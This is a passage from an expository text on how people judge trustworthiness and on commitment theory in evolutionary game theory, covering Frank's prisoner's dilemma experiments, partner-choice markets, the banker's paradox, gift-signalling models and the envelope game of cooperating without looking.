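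### Predicting what a stranger will do

Frank tested his claim about detection with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They put 99 students who hadn't met before into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each player earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the other player earned nothing. The students also predicted what each partner would do.

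About 74 percent of the choices were to cooperate. When students predicted cooperation, they were right 81 percent of the time. When they predicted defection, they were right 57 percent of the time, although only 26 percent of choices were defections. This is much better than chance. The predictions as a whole were right about 76 percent of the time, compared with roughly 65 percent for someone who guessed at random but predicted cooperation equally often. Still, someone who had simply predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74 percent of the time. (The resemblance to Frank's 75 percent equilibrium is a coincidence, since that figure comes from payoffs chosen for illustration.)

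In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay combined three new studies of their own with Frank's experiment and two others, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). In all six, players knew about the game before they talked, so a would-be defector had a reason to seem cooperative. Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means predictions had no connection with what partners did. A ratio of 2 means the odds of predicting cooperation were twice as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected.

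| Study | Conversation | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, reanalysed | 10 minutes, in pairs | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes, in groups of 3 or 4 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes, in groups of 3 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes, in groups of 2 or 3 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
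| All six studies combined | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The first new study found no sign of accuracy, and the results varied a great deal overall. Sparks and colleagues suggest that the larger groups in that study may have made it harder to get to know anyone. The third study had the best result, but its players had more reason to expect that their choices would affect how others treated them later, so it is a less pure test of conscience. Without it, the combined ratio falls to 1.99. All these figures exclude players who openly said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Sparks and colleagues describe accuracy as better than chance but "far from perfect", and they found that people predicted cooperation too often.

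People did worse when they didn't know beforehand what they would have to judge. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three, and only then told them about the game. Each student could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. Afterwards they guessed whether each partner had kept the money or transferred it to them. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, compared with the 108.1 expected by chance.

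In 87 percent of cases, students expected a partner to do what they had done to that partner, so they may have been justifying their own choices. Once Manson and colleagues allowed for this, students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulativeness, which would make sense if some mimics are charming. Outsiders who watched a video of the conversation without knowing about the game did slightly better, with 228 correct guesses out of 409 against 210.4 expected by chance, but this could easily have been luck.

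The two sets of results are compatible. When people know about the game, they can ask for promises and watch how others make them, so they are partly detecting lies. Frank's theory is most directly about that situation. But people often have to choose friends and partners long before they know what they will need from them, and the small-talk experiment may resemble that choice more closely.

### What smiles and scowls reveal

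If people can sometimes predict cooperation, they must be noticing something. In the 2012 experiment by Reed and his colleagues, 158 people played for dollar payoffs identical to Ann and Bob's. They talked beforehand while a camera recorded their faces, and coders classified their expressions by the muscles involved. A felt smile tightens the muscle around the eyes, but a posed smile usually doesn't.

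Reed and DeScioli report that people who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles were felt or posed. The link between smiling and cooperation fits the theory, but if posed smiles also predict cooperation, the difficulty of faking a felt smile can't be the only reason smiles are informative. People who saw the smiles were at most slightly more likely to cooperate. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen someone they could exploit.

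A smile that responds to what the other person is doing may be harder to fake, because it requires attention. *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond* (2018) studied 123 pairs of strangers who talked and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. Responsive smiling predicted cooperation better than the amount of smiling alone. Body language has been a less dependable sign of how people will behave. In 2012, David DeSteno and colleagues found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back or touched their hands and face gave less to a partner afterwards, and that people expected less from a robot that made the same movements. Manson and colleagues coded the same four movements in their own videos and found no connection with defection.

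The relevant sign for threats is anger. In the experiment described earlier, published in 2014 as *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, someone demanding 70 percent of the money received higher offers when they showed an angry face. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* objects that it is unclear what the face commits the angry person to do. It suggests that anger intimidates both by making a person look stronger and by showing that they intend to use their strength.

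*Predictably Angry* (2017) studied people who made their own decisions, unlike the actress in the 2014 experiment. The experimenters photographed responders before telling them about an ultimatum game. They then showed observers pairs of photographs, each pairing someone who had rejected a low offer with someone who had accepted one. Observers picked out the rejecter 10 percent better than chance. Responders who were angry at a low offer were also more likely to reject it. These results give some support to the idea that others can predict a person's anger, but a thief who judged Jones by his face would often be wrong.

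Expressions can persuade people even when they carry no information. Reed and DeScioli asked participants to decide whether a scout was telling the truth about approaching warriors, and told them that three scouts in four were traitors. When the scout looked calm, 25 percent believed her, the same as the share of scouts who were loyal, and when she looked frightened, 39 percent believed her. The scout was again a trained actress who could produce fear on demand, and a mimic with the same skill could gain trust the same way.

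Live expressions can also help people repair a relationship. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026), players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they could see each other's expressions on an avatar, including after one of them had defected. But since the players would meet again, they might have cooperated more even if no feeling bound them.

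### How much accuracy the theory needs

The results of the 1993 experiment imply that students expected cooperation from about 89 percent of those who cooperated and 60 percent of those who defected, so cooperators were about 1.5 times as likely to be trusted as defectors. In a population with three-quarters constrained maximisers, that ratio must be above 2.3 for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward maximisers. If constrained maximisers could read people only as well as these students did, they would get about 3.0 on average and straightforward maximisers about 3.8. Detection would have reduced the straightforward maximisers' lead from 2 to about 0.8.

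The combined evidence is less favourable still, with an odds ratio of 2.19. At that ratio, people who trusted 80 percent of cooperators would also trust about 65 percent of defectors, so they would trust cooperators only 1.2 times as often as defectors. To raise that figure to 2.3 while trusting as many cooperators, they would need an odds ratio of nearly 8. These comparisons are rough, because the experiments sort people by what they did in one game rather than by a lasting disposition, but the gap is large. One conversation between strangers isn't enough to make a conscience profitable if people must deal once with whomever they meet.

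Friends can judge each other more than once. If someone trusted a partner only after three independent judgements, each as good as those in the 1993 experiment, the ratio would rise to about 3.3, which is enough even when only half the population is honest. This helps Frank's argument, since his envelope example was about friends. But the judgements may not be independent, since a mimic who charms someone once can probably do it again. There is also little direct evidence that acquaintance helps. The few acquainted players in Brosig's study predicted each other perfectly, but those in the first study by Sparks and colleagues were right 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

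People also rely on bad evidence. Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser (2022) conclude in their review, *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, that people interpret past behaviour and the circumstances of a choice fairly well, but often misread personal characteristics. They expect women to be more cooperative than men, although the differences are inconsistent. They also expect more from attractive people, who are no more cooperative than others, and then punish them for falling short. Photographs of faces may hold some real information. Little, Jones and colleagues found in *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information* that people could identify cooperators from photographs somewhat better than chance, but the people photographed had only reported whether they would cooperate.

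Rossetti and colleagues find that people pay less attention to such cues once they know how someone has behaved. Useful behaviour includes past cooperation, gifts to charity and perhaps whether the person checks how much they would have to give up before agreeing to help. Relying on past behaviour is sensible, since people who cooperate in one experimental game tend to cooperate in others. But a record of good behaviour has the same weakness as Ann's did when she was only calculating. It is most convincing if she built it up when she could have gained by cheating without being caught, but other people are least likely to have seen what she did on those occasions.

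## Why people choosing partners favour unconditional attachment

Someone looking for a friend, a spouse or a business partner can usually compare several candidates and reject most of them, so the candidates have a reason to offer more than their rivals. If loyal people win better partners this way, loyalty could spread even though it sometimes means passing up a better option. The most valuable kind of loyalty would be unconditional attachment, a tie to a particular person that lasts even when a better option appears or staying requires a large sacrifice.

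### How competition raises the standard

Much of the theory of cooperation is about how an animal can stop its partner from cheating. The animal keeps track of what the partner has done and rewards or punishes it, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, call this partner verification and contrast it with a market, in which an animal compares its partner's offer with what others would offer. The two overlap, because leaving a cheat also punishes it. But a cheat that can easily find a new victim may leave before the old one retaliates.

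They illustrate the difference with two imaginary desert animals. A snake guards its eggs in an open nest, and a bird can lay its own eggs there and shade the nest with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A place in the nest is worth six eggs to a bird, but the bird loses the equivalent of one egg by growing a short tail and three by growing a long one. It has to grow the tail before it applies for a place.

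If only one bird applies, it grows a short tail. The snake would prefer a long one, but turning the bird away would cost it two eggs, so it has no credible threat. If two birds apply, the snake can pick the one with the longer tail, or pick at random if their tails match. The birds' average payoffs are then:

| | Bird 2 grows a short tail | Bird 2 grows a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 grows a short tail | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
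| Bird 1 grows a long tail | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The birds are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each does better with a long tail whatever the other does, so both grow one, and on average they gain nothing. The snake gets six surviving eggs instead of four, without punishing anyone.

This depends on candidates being easy to compare. In Noë and Hammerstein's larger model, candidates evolve to offer more if they sufficiently outnumber the choosers and comparing them takes little time or effort. If comparing them takes a lot, there is another stable outcome in which choosers take whoever comes along and candidates offer little.

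Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that partner choice also shaped human morality. On their view, people who took more than their fair share of what they produced with others lost partners to people who didn't.

However, a tail is easier to judge than loyalty, because the snake can see it and the bird can't shorten it after moving in. Noë and Hammerstein left cheating out of their model to isolate the effect of supply and demand. But someone choosing a spouse has to judge what the spouse will do years later. The market that rewards loyalty also makes it harder to maintain, since, as Hammerstein and Noë (2016) point out in *Biological trade and markets*, an organism may reject one trade because another partner offers a better deal.

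### What a loyal partner is worth

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to invest in a relationship with Bob. She would put in 3 and get back 5 if he stays, but nothing if he leaves. There is a 40 percent chance that he will get a better option. If he would leave for it, her average gain is 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0, but if he would stay anyway, it is 5 − 3 = 2. For her to gain 2 on average from a partner who would leave, she would have to get back more than 8 when he stayed.

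Now suppose the relationship is worth 4 to Bob if it lasts, and the better option, which has a 40 percent chance of appearing, would be worth 9. Once Ann has accepted him, he does better if he is willing to leave, since he then averages 6 instead of 4. But if she can tell that he would leave and rejects him, he has only the chance of the better option, which averages 3.6, slightly less than the 4 he would get by being loyal. If the better option were worth more than 10, he would do better to stay single and wait for it.

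Ann will sometimes misjudge people. The table shows how much more often she must accept loyal candidates than disloyal ones for loyalty to pay.

| Value of the better option | Average cost of staying | Disloyal partner's payoff if accepted | Anyone's payoff if rejected | Required ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 6 |
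| 12 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | Loyalty never pays |

The students in the 1993 experiment by Frank and his colleagues trusted cooperators about 1.5 times as often as defectors. With judgement that accurate, people who ignored a better option would roughly break even if it were worth 6, but the judgement would be far too poor for them to break even if it were worth 9. So partner choice can easily favour people who ignore slightly better offers, but it less readily explains why some people would ignore any offer. Unconditional attachment might still spread if very good offers were rare, or if others found it harder to trust a love that would lapse for a good enough offer.

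Competition for loyal partners would make loyalty more worthwhile. Ann gains 2 from a loyal Bob, and if other people also want him, she may have to give him most of that. The relationship would then be worth nearly 6 to him, and he could gain from being loyal even if his better options were worth up to almost 15.

Unconditional attachment can also be wasteful. If the better option is worth 12, Bob would gain 8 by leaving and Ann would lose 5, so he could leave, pay her 6 and make them both better off. Love has no equivalent of the early termination fee that allows for this in some leases.

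People in long relationships seem to keep less track of favours than models of reciprocity suggest. Back and Flache (2006), in *The Viability of Cooperation Based on Interpersonal Commitment*, cite evidence that people build long-term relationships in which they cooperate largely without conditions. Back (2008), in *The adaptive rationality of interpersonal commitment*, describes earlier simulations in which individuals preferred the partners they had known longest, eventually cooperated with them unconditionally, and could do better than those who played tit for tat. The length of a relationship is a useful guide because a newcomer can't fake it.

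### The banker's paradox

People complain that banks lend money only to those who don't need it. There is some truth in this, because someone who desperately needs a loan is less likely to repay it. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argue that human ancestors faced the same problem with help. A hunter-gatherer who fell ill or broke a leg needed more help but was less likely to repay it.

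A calculating helper would ask whether the person in need would be willing to repay the help, whether she would live long enough and recover well enough to do so, and whether helping someone else would bring more benefit for the same effort. Holding out a branch to a drowning person easily passes this test, because it takes little effort and restores them to full health. Nursing someone through months of a dangerous illness takes far more effort, and the patient may die anyway. Natural selection would therefore seem to favour abandoning people when they most need help.

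Tooby and Cosmides think people partly solve this problem by becoming hard to replace. Suppose Zoe's help is worth 10 to her neighbours, but others could supply 9 of that if she died. Yasmin's help is worth only 6, but nobody else can supply it. If the neighbours would lose 3 by rescuing either woman, and they are self-interested, they will save Yasmin and let Zoe die. The benefit of being hard to replace would explain why people want others to value them as individuals, develop unusual skills, and feel jealous when someone with the same talents joins their circle. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on these traits and relied on familiar observations, such as how often people praise someone as irreplaceable.

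Even irreplaceable people depend on their helpers' calculations. If Yasmin's injury means she can never again do what made her special, her neighbours have no more reason to save her than to save Zoe. She would be safer with what Tooby and Cosmides call a true friend, as opposed to a fair-weather friend. A true friend is deeply engaged in her survival and welfare, and would help even if she could never repay it.

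Evolutionary theorists have modelled this kind of friendship as an insurance game. Each of two friends is either lucky and gets 3, or unlucky and gets nothing. If only one is lucky, that friend can share, leaving both with 2. Sharing means the lucky friend loses 1 and the unlucky one gains 2, so both would benefit from agreeing to it in advance. But once the lucky friend knows the outcome, they have no selfish reason to share.

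If each friend has an independent 50 percent chance of being lucky, two friends who both share get 1.75 each on average, and two who don't share get 1.5. If only one of them shares, that friend averages 1.25 and the other averages 2. Sharing therefore lowers a person's average payoff by 0.25 whichever kind of friend they have. People who share do better overall only if their chance of having a friend who shares is more than 50 percentage points higher than it is for people who don't share, for example 90 percent compared with 30 percent.

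This creates pressure both to care about friends and to tell real care from pretence. This pressure might also explain why people help a friend who has never helped them and say "you would have done the same for me". The Maasai have a relationship called *osotua*, in which partners give only when the other is in need, even if the same person always ends up giving. Such help can also benefit the helper if the friend really is committed, because someone who would save your life can't do so later if you let them die now.

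Partner choice doesn't favour every emotion that works as a commitment device. Someone known to reject unfair offers may get better offers from people who can't avoid dealing with them, but anyone with a choice would rather deal with a person who accepts less. Partner choice therefore supports Frank's account of love and loyalty better than his account of indignation.

### When a gift can prevent desertion

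Two people can abandon a relationship that both of them value because each fears that the other will leave. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, studies this with a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player stays or walks away. A player who walks away gets *w*, and a player who stays while the other leaves gets nothing. If both stay, each gets what the relationship is worth to them, which varies at random between 0 and 1. Players know only their own value.

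Suppose *w* is 0.3. If people were sure their partners would stay, everyone who valued the relationship at more than 0.3 would stay too, which is 70 percent of people. But if a partner has only a 70 percent chance of staying, staying is worthwhile only for those who value the relationship at more than 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Only 57 percent do, which raises the threshold to 0.53, and the same reasoning then raises it to 0.63 and 0.81. At the next step it passes 1 and nobody stays, although 49 percent of pairs would have been better off together.

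Quillien shows that staying always collapses like this when *w* is above 1/4. When *w* is below 1/4, people stay if the relationship is worth more than a stable threshold *β*, which satisfies *β* = *w*/(1 − *β*). If *w* is 0.2, for instance, *β* is about 0.28. Raising *w* within this range makes people worse off on average, because the better alternative makes them trust each other less.

Quillien then lets both players send a gift before they decide, at a cost of *c* to the sender. People who plan to leave gain nothing from sending one, because they will get *w* whatever their partner does. People who hope to stay benefit from reassuring their partner. A gift can therefore be an honest signal even if it is useless to the person who gets it. Exactly two conventions about what a gift means are stable:

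| Convention | What someone who sends a gift does | Condition for stability | Senders when *w* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05 | Pairs in which both stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Stays only if a gift comes back | *w* < 1 − 2√*c* | 62% | 38% |
| Unconditional commitment | Stays either way | *w* < (1 − *c*)/2 | 33% | 35% |

Both conventions preserve many relationships that would otherwise end. Unconditional commitment can survive when gifts are expensive, but it always fails before *w* reaches half of a relationship's maximum value. Conditional commitment can withstand more temptation if gifts are cheap. When *c* is 0.01, it is stable until *w* reaches 0.8, whereas unconditional commitment fails just below 0.5.

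Quillien also simulated populations of 300 agents over 25,000 generations. Both conventions evolved from populations in which nobody sent gifts or stayed. Free gifts did much less to keep agents together once *w* was above 1/4, because agents who meant to leave could send them too, so the gifts lost their meaning.

"Unconditional" has a narrow meaning in this model. It means that people who send a gift stay whether or not they get one back, and they do so because they value the relationship highly. They also know from the start what leaving would be worth. Nobody sends a gift, settles down and then gets a much better offer, which is the temptation that love has to withstand in Frank's theory. Quillien suggests extending the model to relationships in which temptations recur, where people might need to signal their commitment periodically. (Anniversary presents come to mind.)

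### What costly help reveals

Among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, women who hunt small animals share their catch with their hunting partners and then everyone else in camp. Better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch and don't get more meat in return. The women say a major difficulty is finding a partner who will split the catch evenly, and women who share generously tend to hunt with others who do. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a model in which people show how much they value someone by making sacrifices to help them.

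The model has two stages. A helper can first give something up to benefit someone, who then decides whether to trust the helper. If they do, the helper either honours or betrays that trust. *V* is how much the helper cares about the other person's payoff. It is 1 if they care about it as much as their own, 0 if they don't care at all, and negative if they want the other person to do badly.

With Ann and Bob's original payoffs, each gets 2 if Bob doesn't trust Ann, and 4 if he trusts her and she repays his trust. If she betrays him, she gets 6 and he gets nothing. She therefore repays his trust if 4 + 4*V* is greater than 6, which means *V* must be above 0.5.

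Suppose Ann can first do Bob a favour that lowers her payoff by 4.5 and raises his by 2. If she intends to betray him, the favour isn't worthwhile, because his trust gains her only 4. Bob's payoff doesn't affect her decision, because he gains 2 from the favour and loses 2 from the betrayal. But if she values his payoff at three-quarters of her own (*V* = 0.75) and intends to repay his trust, she gains 2 herself, and he gains 4 from the favour and her cooperation, which is worth 3 to her. The favour is then worthwhile, because her total gain of 5 exceeds 4.5. Bob can therefore trust anyone who does him this favour, although a few trustworthy people, with *V* between 0.5 and 0.625, won't find it worthwhile.

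Ann calculates throughout this example. She wouldn't do the favour for Bob's sake alone, because his benefit of 2 is worth only 1.5 to her. She does it partly to win his trust, yet the favour is still good evidence that he can trust her. The example therefore counts against the view that calculation and reliability are simply opposites.

However, with *V* at three-quarters, she would still betray Bob if doing so earned her more than 7. The favour shows that she cares about him enough to resist the temptation they both expect, which is less than unconditional attachment. Her feelings may also change. Barclay and colleagues note that people come to value others less when they are about to leave the group, or when new conflicts of interest arise.

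Making a sacrifice to help someone won't always be a useful signal. With these payoffs, if Bob values Ann's payoff more than half as much as his own, he will trust her without asking for evidence, because he minds less if she gains at his expense. People who hardly care about each other won't make the sacrifice needed to send the signal. Signalling is also unlikely when being let down is still better than not cooperating. A hunter who leaves others to gather firewood can gather it herself if they don't, so she has little reason to test them first.

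### Loving someone because it pays

A husband who loves his wife because loyal men attract better wives seems to have what Williams called "one thought too many". He may seem even worse than the husband Williams criticised, who at least wanted to know whether saving his wife was right. If he stays because it benefits him, she should also expect him to leave when it no longer does, so this explanation of his loyalty seems to imply that he isn't loyal.

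The usual reply is Pinker's distinction between a trait's evolutionary function and a person's motive. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception still feel it. Similarly, a husband may be thinking only of his wife even if love evolved because it made people attractive partners.

Tooby and Cosmides observe that many people get angry when they first hear the claim that friendship is only an exchange of favours. People often enjoy helping without expecting anything back, and a person who insists on repaying a favour immediately seems less like a friend. Some theorists regard these protests as a cover for manipulation, but Tooby and Cosmides take them as evidence that friendship doesn't work like tit for tat, even though it evolved because it brought benefits.

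This reply doesn't show that any particular person's love will last. A husband whose love faded whenever his wife became less useful could, like the fickle suitor, sincerely deny having a selfish motive. Someone who learns the theory might also start asking whether their loyalty still benefits them, which would turn the function into a motive.

### Whether the distrust is justified

People might be wrong to distrust calculating helpers, even if natural selection explains why they do. Partner choice favours suspicion that was useful on average to people's ancestors, but that suspicion may be unfair to many of those suspected. An impartial helper, who might leave a partner for the sake of strangers, is a good test of whether the distrust is justified.

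Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton tried to show that a consequentialist could still be a real friend. His "sophisticated consequentialist" acts from affection and doesn't ordinarily calculate, but he would "seek to live a different sort of life" if he stopped thinking his own was morally defensible. He can justify having friends because people without close relationships tend to burn out and do less good.

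Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, describes three objections to consequentialist friendship. Neera Badhwar argues that friends must value each other as ends, and that this is inconsistent with justifying friendship by its results. William Wilcox doubts that anyone could combine Railton's condition with strong personal commitment. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argue that a person disposed to end friendships whenever he could do more good isn't an authentic friend. Woodcock isn't convinced that any of these objections rules out consequentialist friendship in principle. He thinks the practical difficulty is how often a consequentialist should check whether he could do more good elsewhere. If he checks constantly, he will keep finding strangers who need him more, and his friendships will dissolve, but if he hardly ever checks, he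 will sometimes favour his friends when he could easily do much more good for others.

In the earlier example, Bob's value to Ann depends on how often Railton's condition would make him leave. If he would leave in 5 percent of cases, investing in him is worth 0.95 × 5 − 3 = 1.75 to her, almost as much as the 2 she would get from an unconditionally loyal partner. If he would leave in 40 percent of cases, he is worth nothing to her, like the selfish partner. Woodcock expects the conflict to arise often for people in rich countries, since they could nearly always do more good by helping someone in desperate need. But how often it arises depends on facts about burnout and opportunities to help, and he warns against simple rules.

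If Ann falls ill and can't repay her friends, a selfish calculator becomes more likely to leave, but an impartial helper has more reason to stay, unless someone else needs him even more. He is therefore much less subject to the banker's paradox, in which people struggle to get help when they most need it because they are unlikely to repay it, so Ann would be wrong to distrust him for the same reason she distrusts the selfish calculator.

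Some philosophers would say that Ann has reason to be dissatisfied even if Bob never leaves. In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire argue that a friend's interests should matter to us across the right range of circumstances, and that they should matter because we care about the friend. The theory of commitment readily explains why people want a friend who stays. It can explain why they care about the friend's motives only as a way of predicting who will stay, since affection may be a better predictor than principle. If Ann already knew that Bob would stay, she would no longer need his motives to predict it, but she might still mind that he stayed on principle. Either the theory leaves out part of what people want from friends, or that part is a habit of suspicion that persists even when they have no reason for it.

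The theory justifies some distrust. Ann has good reason to prefer a partner who is less likely to leave, and a partner's habit of weighing his own interests is some evidence that he will leave. But this gives her no reason to think he is a worse person, and it gives the strangers he might have helped no reason to share her preference. She can reasonably want a husband who would save her first and a ship's captain who would save as many passengers as possible, and these preferences conflict only if the same man is both.

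## The envelope game, a model of cooperating without checking the cost

People can't see how long someone's affection will last, but they can often see someone working out whether to help. Suppose a man invites a colleague to his talk, and she asks how long it will last before agreeing to come. He will probably appreciate her coming less than if she had agreed at once. Ordinary reciprocity can't explain the difference, because it depends on what people do, and she comes in both cases. Hoffman and colleagues, who use this example in lecture slides, explain it with a model called the envelope game. In the game, people can earn trust by "not looking", which means deciding whether to cooperate without first finding out what it will cost them.

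### The rules

Ann and Bob play a series of rounds, each with four steps:

1. Chance sets how much Ann could get by defecting, and a sealed envelope holds the answer.
2. Ann chooses whether to open the envelope.
3. Ann cooperates or defects.
4. Bob, who has seen both of her choices, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there may be another round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
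|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the temptation is low | 0.8 |
| *w* | Chance of another round if Bob continues | 0.8 |
| *a* | Ann's payoff when she cooperates | 1 |
| *b* | Bob's payoff when she cooperates | 1 |
| *d* | Bob's payoff when she defects | −5 |
| *c_l* | Ann's payoff from defecting when the temptation is low | 2 |
| *c_h* | Ann's payoff from defecting when the temptation is high | 12 |

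In a single round, Ann always gets more by defecting, even when the temptation is low, as it is in most rounds. Bob gains when she cooperates and loses when she defects, and the model assumes that he loses so much that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is negative. Here it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If Ann cooperated only when the temptation was low, she would cooperate in four rounds out of five, but Bob would still be better off without her.

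### Why not looking can pay

If Ann always cooperates and Bob always continues, she gets *a* in each round. Since any round could be the last, the relationship is worth *a* + *aw* + *aw*² + … to her on average, which adds up to *a*/(1 − *w*), or 5 in the example.

Suppose Bob will leave if Ann either looks or defects. Once she has looked, she has lost him whatever she does next, so she may as well defect. On average this earns her 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. Defecting without looking also earns 4 on average. Cooperating without looking is therefore stable if

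*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c_l* + (1 − *p*) × *c_h*

and since 5 is more than 4, Ann leaves the envelope shut and cooperates.

Now suppose Bob doesn't mind her looking and leaves only if she defects. When she finds a temptation of 2, she cooperates, because she would lose a relationship worth 5 by taking it. When she finds 12, she takes it. She would cooperate every time only if the relationship were worth at least as much as the highest temptation:

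*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c_h*

This fails, because 5 is less than 12. Not looking makes cooperation possible because Ann then weighs the relationship against the average temptation instead of the highest one. How much this matters depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. If the chance of another round falls below 75 percent, Ann will defect even without looking. If it rises above about 92 percent, the relationship is worth more than 12, and Ann will cooperate even if Bob lets her look.

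The example gives these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob leaves if she looks | Bob leaves if she defects | Bob always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Ann looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Ann looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 3.2, −0.2 | 8.9, −0.6 | 3.2, −0.2 |
| Ann always defects | 4, −5 | 4, −5 | 4, −5 |

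Ann would most like Bob to let her look and to leave only after she defects, because she could then average 8.9. But Bob would lose under this arrangement, so he has reason to object to her looking, even though looking doesn't itself harm him.

As long as Ann never looks, Bob gets 5 even if he ignores whether she looks, so he might stop paying attention, and then she could start looking. Hoffman and colleagues answer that if there is even a small chance of Ann looking, Bob does better by paying attention. They also considered a wider range of strategies and found no further equilibria, provided that players don't randomise or change their behaviour according to the round.

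### Learning not to look

Hardly anyone works through these inequalities before deciding to keep an envelope shut. People just feel that some questions are wrong to ask. Hoffman and colleagues therefore simulated a population of Anns and a population of Bobs in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. The same mathematics can describe evolution, imitation of successful people or learning from experience. For each of 50 values of *a*, the researchers started the populations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and ran them for 1,000 generations.

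The populations settled in one of three ways. In some runs the Anns always defected and nearly all the Bobs always left. In others the Anns cooperated without looking, while some Bobs left anyone who looked and the rest left only after a defection. In the remaining runs all the Anns cooperated, some after looking and some without, and every Bob ignored whether they had looked. Each outcome was stable under the same conditions as in the analysis above.

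With the payoffs in the table, the second outcome lasts only if at least 68 percent of Bobs leave a partner who looks. Otherwise, an Ann who looks and takes only the big temptations will do better than one who never looks.

The outcome in which everyone defects is harder to dismiss, because it is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. If every Bob leaves after one round, Ann does best by defecting in that round, and if every Ann defects, Bob has no reason to stay. In the example, an Ann who cooperates without looking does better than one who always defects only if more than three-quarters of Bobs would stay with her. The repeated game is therefore better at explaining how this kind of trust can last than how it begins.

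### A single meeting

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) avoids this problem by changing the order of events. Ann again decides whether to look, but before she cooperates or defects, Bob now decides whether to stay. If he leaves, both get nothing. They meet only once. Ann also now does better by cooperating when the temptation is low, so she has a reason to defect only when it is high.

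In their simulations, Ann and Bob each get 4 if she cooperates. If she defects, she gets 1 when the temptation is low and 5 when it is high, and Bob loses 2 or 10 respectively. Working backwards from Ann's last choice gives a single prediction for each value of *p*:

| Chance of a low temptation | If Ann doesn't look | If Ann looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Defecting averages 4.6, so she would defect and Bob leaves | Bob would average −8.6, so he leaves | No relationship |
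| 40% | Defecting averages 3.4, so she cooperates and both get 4 | Bob would average −4.4, so he leaves | She cooperates without looking |
| 80% | Defecting averages 1.8, so she cooperates and both get 4 | Ann averages 4.2 and Bob 1.2, so he stays | She looks, and cooperates 80% of the time |

In general, Ann cooperates without looking when *p* is at least (*c_h* − *a*)/(*c_h* − *c_l*) but less than −*d_h*/(*b* − *d_h*), where *d_h* is Bob's payoff if she defects when the temptation is high. In this example, *p* must be between 25 and 71 percent. If Bob lost only 2 from her defection when the temptation was high, and 10 when it was low, the upper limit would drop to 33 percent. Not looking is therefore most useful when Bob has the most to lose on the occasions that tempt Ann most.

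Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players in each role. Everyone started out defecting or leaving, and players tended to copy those who did better, with occasional random changes. The populations still reached the predicted result in all three cases.

Ann cooperates less when temptation is rarer, which may seem odd. At 80 percent, Bob would like to threaten to leave if she looks, since he would get 4 instead of 1.2 if the threat worked. But once she has looked, he still gains by staying, so she can ignore the threat. Bob therefore has a commitment problem too. He would be better off if her looking offended him so much that he would leave anyway, and she knew it. An emotion of the kind Frank described might still help him here.

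The repeated game keeps Ann from looking by assuming that if she ever did, she would defect from then on, however small the temptation. The one-shot version also avoids this awkward assumption. In it, Ann still cooperates after looking if it suits her, as people in real life probably would.

### How the model differs from Frank's

Frank's theory works only if love or guilt lasts until the temptation comes. In the envelope game, Ann can defect whenever she likes, but she cooperates because, given what she knows, she expects to do worse by defecting. Bob doesn't need to know how long her feelings will last, provided she can't secretly check the cost of cooperating.

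This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it solves fewer problems. In the single prisoner's dilemma described at the start, Ann gains exactly 2 by defecting, whatever Bob does. She has nothing to find out, so refusing to look can't help her. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that their model and Frank's agree only when the committed act is worthwhile on average. In Frank's account, emotions could bind people even to acts that never benefit them materially at the time of acting.

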